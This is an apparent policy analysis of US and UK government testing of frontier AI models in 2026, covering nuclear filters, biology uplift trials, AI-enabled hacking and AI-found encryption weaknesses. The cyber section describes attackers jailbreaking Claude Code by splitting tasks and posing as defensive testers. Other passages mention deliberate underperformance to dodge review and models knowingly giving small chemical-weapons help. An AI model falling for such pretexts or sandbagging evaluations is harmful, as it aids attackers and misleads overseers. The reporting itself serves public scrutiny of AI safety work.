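UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June, but Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them.

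A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

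The security reason makes sense for a model that is very good at finding flaws, since the United States might want to repair its own networks before anyone abroad has access. It is less persuasive as a reason to withhold access from Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, whose institute had tested earlier models without any reported leak. If American officials were worried about leaks, they could have asked for tighter security at the institute or for joint tests.

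In principle, the request changed only the order of testing, but a British team that has to wait for an American one may get no time to test before launch. Once a model is public, UK AISI can test it as any customer can, though it still needs the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. In its Mythos 5.1 announcement, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Britain had no legal power to require access, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

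The arrangement also means the United States loses some of Britain's help with testing. A second team can find jailbreaks that the first team missed, and Britain was paying for one of the best-funded teams in the world. American officials accepted this loss in return for seeing the models first, at a time when their own civilian testing centre had a small budget and no permanent director.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

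The government has good reasons to keep the contents of its tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models on them, and scores would no longer be a good measure of a model's general ability. Attackers could learn from the tests which techniques the NSA considers most effective. Some tests may also draw on intelligence about a particular adversary, and publishing them could expose how the agency obtained it.

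A secret threshold is harder to defend, because the NSA could publish a description of the dangerous abilities and keep the scores classified. The companies' own thresholds, such as OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability, describe such abilities without giving away test questions. One reason to keep the scores secret is that a developer that knew the exact passing score could make its model slightly worse at the tested tasks to avoid the review.

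These arguments hardly apply to the procedure. Publishing who takes part, how long each step lasts and how a company can dispute a finding would not reveal any test questions. The White House has decided that the framework does not need to be classified, and has shown a draft to three companies that compete with the rest of the industry. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, argues that keeping the rules among a few powerful people is "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that more openness could prevent.

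Such mistakes could happen by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA gives each model 100 hacking tasks and covers any model that solves at least 60. One company's model solves 61 and another's solves 58. If the tasks are independent, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 5 tasks. A repeat of the test could easily put the second model above the line and the first below it. Yet only the first company would face a request for up to 30 days' access before its partners could have the model. An outside statistician could quickly identify this problem, but only with access to the scores, which even the companies may not have.

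Other safety agencies publish much more. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Publishing AI test results carries a risk that publishing crash data doesn't, because a detailed account of a jailbreak might help an attacker. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation showed a workable compromise, since the testers published the design and results but kept some of the benchmarks private.

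The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors to check the NSA's work without publishing it. The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch an error. The assessors would come from federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit organisations that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE.

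These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers because their outside work is restricted. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. That may be optimistic for a review that lasts at most 30 days, unless the assessors finish most of their benchmark checks before a model arrives.

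The proposal would deal well with technical errors like the one in the example. It would do less about political pressure, because the assessors would depend for much of their income on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that also reported to Congress would be freer to disagree.

The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for selecting the trusted partners who get early access to a covered model. Early access helps a company defend its networks and also benefits its business, but the government has published no criteria for choosing who gets it. With published criteria, a regional hospital group or water utility could see whether it qualified, and ask why a better-connected company had got the model first.

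## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024 to assess its Claude models, because the knowledge needed to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons is classified. The partnership has since produced a tool that Anthropic's staff can run without knowing the classified information behind it.

### From a secret assessment to a filter

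NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about power stations, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. With such a list, a company can recognise worrying conversations without learning which answers would help someone build a bomb.

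Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or benign. Testing it was difficult because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process.

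In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. Its only errors were therefore missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). With 300 prompts, that leaves only about 80 benign ones. A filter that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of benign conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of 80.

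In real traffic, hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. Suppose 100,000 people have innocent conversations about nuclear matters and ten have dangerous ones. A filter with a 3 per cent error rate would catch nine or ten of the dangerous conversations and raise 3,000 false alarms.

Anthropic runs the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It has raised some false alarms, for example when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But they were using deliberately alarming prompts, and a spy would presumably be more careful.

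Anthropic said it would share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. The 2025 figures remain the main public evidence of how well the filter works. Anthropic has since removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds in its safety framework, so a worrying result in those areas would no longer trigger any action under it.

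### Why biology ranks so high

A nuclear weapon requires rare material that governments guard closely, while one of the main obstacles to making a contagious disease is expertise, which AI models can partly supply. Such a disease can also spread far beyond the place where an attacker releases it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

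In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) describe how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes to a White House briefing in 2023. He said they held ingredients for a deadly pandemic and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson think AI companies act on the risk of chatbots helping people make biological weapons out of both real concern and fear of legal liability.

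For a long time, almost all the evidence came from demonstrations and tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models, which included five cases of biological research that could have helped weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic was more cautious because the research also had legitimate uses.

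The users in these cases were scientists. Most studies of uplift, by contrast, test beginners.

### What the uplift studies found

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The only laboratory training participants received was in safety.

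Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

A difference of one person is weak evidence. The researchers had planned for about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the other group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect on beginners using mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

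AI helps novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two groups could be compared. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

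These results are consistent with each other if practical skill is now the main obstacle for a beginner. A model can explain a procedure, but the beginner still has to carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. Hong's team found that the models frequently suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, errors that a trained biologist would be more likely to spot.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test Amazon ran on one of its own models before release, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study recruited 527 people with a little scientific education to write attack plans. Some used only public tools such as a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan the next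 day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which the model had influenced. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale.

Only radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four, which is surprising because the industry worries most about biology. The radiological result also casts some doubt on Anthropic's decision, a few months earlier, to drop its radiological threshold. But these results come from one model, and nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists had to guess how well they would work.

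Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 20 novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Beam, the developer's new model, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Kimi group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but the difference was not statistically significant and one participant had an outsized effect on it. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift. A comparison between two models cannot show this, because it doesn't measure how well the novices would have done without either.

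*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing estimates from such different studies and recommends measuring uplift separately for each type of user. A lone attacker may learn a lot from a model and still fail in the laboratory. An organised group can pool its members' skills. A state programme already has experts, so it may gain relatively little, but a small improvement could matter more there because the programme has the staff and equipment to use it.

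In Anthropic's tests, biologists who red-teamed Claude Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Five teams is a small sample, but the results suggest that AI can already replace some specialist knowledge when the user is a trained scientist.

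### Acting without a clear answer

Developers have mostly responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards before they have proof of danger. Anthropic's 2025 trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group, who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, while others also used a version of Claude without safeguards. Though this trial was small, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) recorded no comparable trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

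When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse. Anthropic called this a precaution, saying it could no longer rule out the danger given the model's improving test scores. It has treated later models the same way. For Mythos 5.1, it applied the safeguards that match CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic training to make known weapons, though it said it was hard to be fully confident that any model had crossed that threshold.

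In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company therefore restricted access to the model's help with advanced biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. These restrictions may also deprive vaccine researchers of useful help.

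Amazon, which had a clearer finding to act on, trained its model on examples of the radiological misuse it had identified and updated its content filters. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Developers that wait for better evidence would often wait too long. Hong's team finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A company that required a statistically significant laboratory result before adding safeguards would be deciding about models it had already replaced. Adding safeguards before such a result is reasonable for a danger on this scale, provided that developers keep testing and are willing to relax restrictions that prove unnecessary.

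Chemical weapons get less attention than biological ones. Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos 5.1 in this area all concerned biology, so its judgement on chemistry depended heavily on a few experts, who disagreed. Two thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a score of zero. Anthropic had already found in other tests, in February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when operating a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

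Hersman and Nelson argue that the industry focuses too much on a lone terrorist making a pandemic virus. Making a chemical weapon involves different steps, so a biology test doesn't reliably show whether a model could help make one. They also point out that someone who tries a chemical attack today may be practising for a biological one, and that tests designed only for the worst case would miss that warning sign.

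### What the government does about biology

The American government has several ways to reduce these risks, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Measure | Danger covered | Who takes part | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's work with Anthropic | Nuclear and radiological | Anthropic, by choice | Anthropic can add safeguards |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Biological, chemical, cyber and others | Five developers, by choice | CAISI tells the developer |
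| DNA order screening, as the 2025 Action Plan proposed | Biological | Research institutions with federal money | The supplier can refuse the order |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking | Developers, by choice | The government asks for up to 30 days' early access |

CAISI has tested models for biological risks jointly with developers. For example, Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Opus 4.5 included a red-teaming exercise with the centre. CSET notes that the centre's work with the national laboratories on classified data builds on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments.

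Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA by post. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening happens at a later stage than safeguards on AI models and has a big advantage over them, because it can stop an attacker regardless of which model gave the advice, including one the attacker downloaded and stripped of its refusals.

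Under the Action Plan's proposal, a private buyer could still choose a supplier that doesn't screen orders. AI may also make screening less reliable. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would evade screening, and a model that could do so would weaken one of the main defences against its own misuse. Suppliers will need to update their screening as models improve. DNA screening also doesn't protect against chemical or nuclear weapons.

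### Why the June order left biology out

Executive Order 14409 set a threshold for hacking and none for biology. The administration has not publicly explained why.

Officials may have thought that other programmes already dealt with biology. The table partly supports this, since CAISI was testing for biological risks under agreements it had renewed or signed a month earlier. But no programme in the table defines a level of biological ability at which the government must act. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, considers this a serious weakness. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the country needs clear triggers for action before a crisis.

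Hacking was also the more urgent problem in June. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown in April how good models had become at exploiting software flaws, whereas the best laboratory trial in biology had found no clear effect. The order's main tool, early access for defenders, also suits hacking better because a company can fix software flaws within weeks. A month's warning would help much less against a new disease, because vaccines and drugs usually take far longer to develop.

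This explains the order well, but not Trump's decision three days later to rescind NSM-25, which contained the public instructions to test for biological and chemical dangers. If officials left biology out of the order because it needed different treatment, they could have provided that treatment in the new memorandum, and may have done so in its classified annex. On the public evidence there is a gap, but it is in the policy as a whole more than in the order, which was about cybersecurity.

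The evidence has also changed since June. Anthropic's September report covered misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic (2026) noted that, with one exception, none of it involved Fable or Mythos-class models. So people were seeking help with dangerous biology from models weaker than the company's best. This doesn't prove that the models would have made an attack succeed, but it weakens the argument that biology can be left without a trigger because the danger has appeared only in research.

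*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study led by a former White House homeland security adviser, argues that AI, cheaper DNA and laboratory automation are giving new groups abilities that only state programmes once had. It proposes combining prevention with better detection of outbreaks, tracing of attackers and preparation for a response. A government that took this approach would depend less on predicting which model will cross a threshold.

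### What each side could tell the other

Hersman and Nelson argue that governments must supply the threat information that developers lack. Intelligence agencies may know which groups want a chemical weapon and what is stopping them, and a developer could use this to decide what to test. Developers have records of suspicious users, which the agencies would like to see. Hersman and Nelson propose joint teams cleared to see both kinds of information.

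One objection to briefing AI developers on intelligence is that agencies cannot share some of it without exposing its sources. A developer that changed its filters the day after a secret briefing might also alert the people under surveillance. Information about what a terrorist group doesn't know could itself be dangerous if it leaked.

The nuclear filter shows how to avoid part of this problem. The NNSA gave Anthropic signs to look for without revealing the underlying secrets. An agency could do the same for chemical weapons, for example by adding a few warning signs from an investigation to a longer list so that nobody could tell which ones came from intelligence.

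Dangerous questions would be harder to identify in biology than in nuclear weapons design. Governments have kept much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons secret for decades, so an unusual question about bomb design stands out. Biologists publish most of their work, and a scientist studying how a virus spreads may ask the same questions as someone planning to spread it. A list of suspicious topics would therefore flag many innocent researchers. The NNSA also had a relatively clear idea of which knowledge it was protecting, whereas biologists disagree about which research is too dangerous to publish.

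For biology, the more useful information may be about people and institutions, such as which laboratories work for a foreign weapons programme. Anthropic could then look more closely at accounts linked to those laboratories without blocking every virologist. It already shares intelligence about misuse with the authorities, but it decides what to share and when. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that agencies have trusted channels to developers and enough expertise to check what the companies tell them. An agency without that expertise could receive a developer's warning and be unable to tell whether a user was making a vaccine or a weapon.

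## Cyberattack capability

By 2025, criminals and spies were already using AI models to break into real computer networks, whereas most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from tests and a few suspicious accounts. The US government and the developers came closer to agreeing on hacking than on any other danger. Both consider it urgent and want defenders to have the strongest models before attackers do, but they agree less about who should control what those models discover.

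### Real attacks in 2025

Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI was enabling cybercrime, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In one case, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

The best-documented state operation became public in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In September, the company had detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group breached a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state.

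The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

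This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and the company did not name the victims. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures the model's share of the labour, not its uplift. A capable state group could probably have broken into the same networks with its own staff. The model let a few people attack many targets at once, which worries security agencies because a shortage of skilled hackers has long limited their adversaries.

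### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the victim would not allow. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic later repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

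Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *The Mythos Race* (Lohrmann, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the programme in the same week that Trump signed the June order on AI and cybersecurity. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026).

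Outside tests of Mythos Preview mattered more than usual because a company gets a lot of publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell.

### What outsiders found

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, using two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model has to break into a small practice system and recover a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

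The second exercise was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

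Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a separate exercise built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment.

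Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. At the old pace, models would have reached this level around November, so defenders had less time to prepare than they might have expected.

Epoch AI was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The number of flaws found depends heavily on how much time and money people spend looking. Thousands of discoveries are less impressive if an older model could have made many of them with the same effort but nobody had tried.

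A model that is much better at finding software flaws threatens everybody, including organisations that install every update. A model that is mainly better at exploiting them is most dangerous to organisations that update slowly, because attackers can learn from each published repair where the old version is weak. Many hospitals and local utilities update slowly, which is a good reason for the June order's emphasis on helping them.

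### Why the two sides agreed

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued an unusual joint warning to governments and businesses about frontier AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

Two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave almost the same estimate, warning in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of the signatories sell security products and would profit from alarm, but the intelligence agencies, which had nothing to sell, had already reached the same conclusion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)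 gave a longer timeframe in its *Cyber chief* announcement, which warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

Hacking tests give clear results, and both governments and developers had seen real attacks. Their interests were also compatible. A developer's main contribution to preventing biological weapons is refusing requests, which annoys some customers and earns nothing. But a model that can hack can also help with defense, so developers can sell it to defenders, and government networks benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs the software they run on. Giving defenders early access therefore suits both the companies and the security agencies, though they may disagree about who should get it first.

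### One ability with two uses

A programmer has to find a software flaw before repairing it, and may need to write an exploit to prove that it is serious. An attacker would ask an AI model for help with the same tasks, so filters that block such requests also hinder defenders. These filters usually cannot verify whether the person asking owns the software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories of the August letter expected models to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months, even as AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

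Project Glasswing and the June order both deal with this by controlling who gets a model and when. The order's trusted partners get access much as Anthropic's partners did in April, except that the government can have the model first, for up to 30 days.

A head start over attackers helps defenders only to the extent that they can repair flaws before it ends. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a model can produce vulnerability reports faster than they can read them.

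Suppose a model finds 100 flaws in a widely used program, 15 of which attackers could realistically exploit, and the maintainers can repair 20 in the month before the model's general release. If they repair flaws in random order, they will on average fix 3 of the dangerous ones (20 per cent of 15) and leave 12 open. If somebody has already identified the dangerous flaws, the maintainers can repair all 15, five times as many, and still have time for 5 others.

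To speed up repairs, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October 2026. It sends model-generated bug reports to open-source projects that ask for them, without anyone reviewing the reports first. Skipping the review gets warnings to maintainers sooner, but leaves them to sort real flaws from false ones. Making the service optional is sensible, since a project with two volunteers might be better off without it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes a new programme in which 11 security firms use Claude to protect industrial equipment.

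### The clearinghouse

The June order required a clearinghouse that could do this sorting. According to the text in the Federal Register, it should coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't duplicate work, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. The Treasury had 30 days to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that chose to join.

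The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the deadline. It brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department with open-source organisations and infrastructure companies that the government did not name. Anthropic was expected to join, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

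Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but mostly cannot order them. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would fit in with CISA's existing programmes. The United States already had two public catalogues of software flaws, so another list would add little. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse*, reported that analysts were asking whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed, which was harder than finding more of them.

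A month later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but believed Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. The example above suggests that this more modest role would still be valuable. Little is public about what Gold Eagle has done since, so it is hard to tell whether it plays that role. The time between a report and a repair, and the share of users who then install the repair, would be better measures of its success than the number of flaws it receives.

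Companies also have reasons to be careful about what they send. A central list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it, and at the launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. The order gives a consulting role to the NSA, which spies on foreign networks that may contain the same flaws.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

Most software flaws are mistakes in a particular program, and its maker can fix them with an update. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is much harder to fix because it affects every product that uses the method, however well the product is programmed. Fixing it means replacing the method everywhere, which takes years.

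Governments had already begun replacing some of their cryptography because quantum computers may eventually solve the mathematical problems that protect much of today's internet traffic. NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to protect their most important systems with new encryption keys by 2030 and new digital signatures by 2031, and to finish the transition by 2035.

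AI then gave a second reason to hurry. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken a proposed post-quantum signature method and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind some of the new standards. None of these results put a working system at risk. The discoveries the US government announced on 2 December, however, concerned methods in use, and the companies handled them very differently.

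| Anthropic's findings in 2026 | Effect on systems in use | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| July: a signature method and reduced AES | None at present | Both attacks |
| November: mathematics behind some new standards | No practical effect at present | The research, after Anthropic had shown it to the government and outside cryptographers |
| December: methods in current use, also studied by OpenAI | Real weaknesses, but no immediate threat to the public | That the weaknesses exist |

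In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected methods, their own techniques and the exact dates of discovery. They also limited access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. Both now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027; they had originally expected this to take several years.

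In the government's announcement three days earlier, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Separately, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

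The two messages are compatible because spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they have the means. The NSA says adversaries are already recording traffic for this purpose. Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for 15 years, and an attack on its encryption becomes practical in 10. Spies could then read any messages they recorded before the ministry changed its encryption, while those messages still needed to be secret. If the change takes four years, the ministry exposes four years of messages. If it takes one year, the ministry exposes only one.

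*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) examines the guidance that the NSA published with its warning. The agency tells operators to remove several encryption methods that the government has never approved for these networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It does not say that anyone has broken these methods. For equipment that cannot yet use the new standards, it suggests larger versions of established methods as a stopgap.

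Eight technology companies supported the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but also advised businesses to move quickly.

Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned methods currently in use. He told journalists that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed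 that the date was not optional. He estimated that the new encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

### The case against so much secrecy

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) complained that the public had to piece together from fragments what was happening. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, posted one short statement late on 3 December that named no methods. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. The most useful technical information therefore came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

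Withholding the techniques is easy to justify, because nobody can replace the affected methods in a few weeks. Whether to withhold the names of those methods is harder to decide. If the names were published, a hospital could start with the systems that use the weak methods, but attackers would also know where to point their own AI models, which could greatly shorten their search. For now, the case for withholding the names seems stronger, since the advice is to move to the same new standards whichever method is weak. That case will weaken as the most important systems finish moving. The government has given no date for publishing more.

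### Whether the NSA asked developers to stop

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the government and AI developers had been privately discussing the risk of AI breaking encryption since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The developers had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to the report, which named no sources, the administration asked them to pause this work, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

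The NSA has not confirmed that it asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. On 8 December it disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted the same day that the agency had not said whether it made the request. The NSA's denial that it was slowing AI in general could be true even if it had asked for a pause in one line of research.

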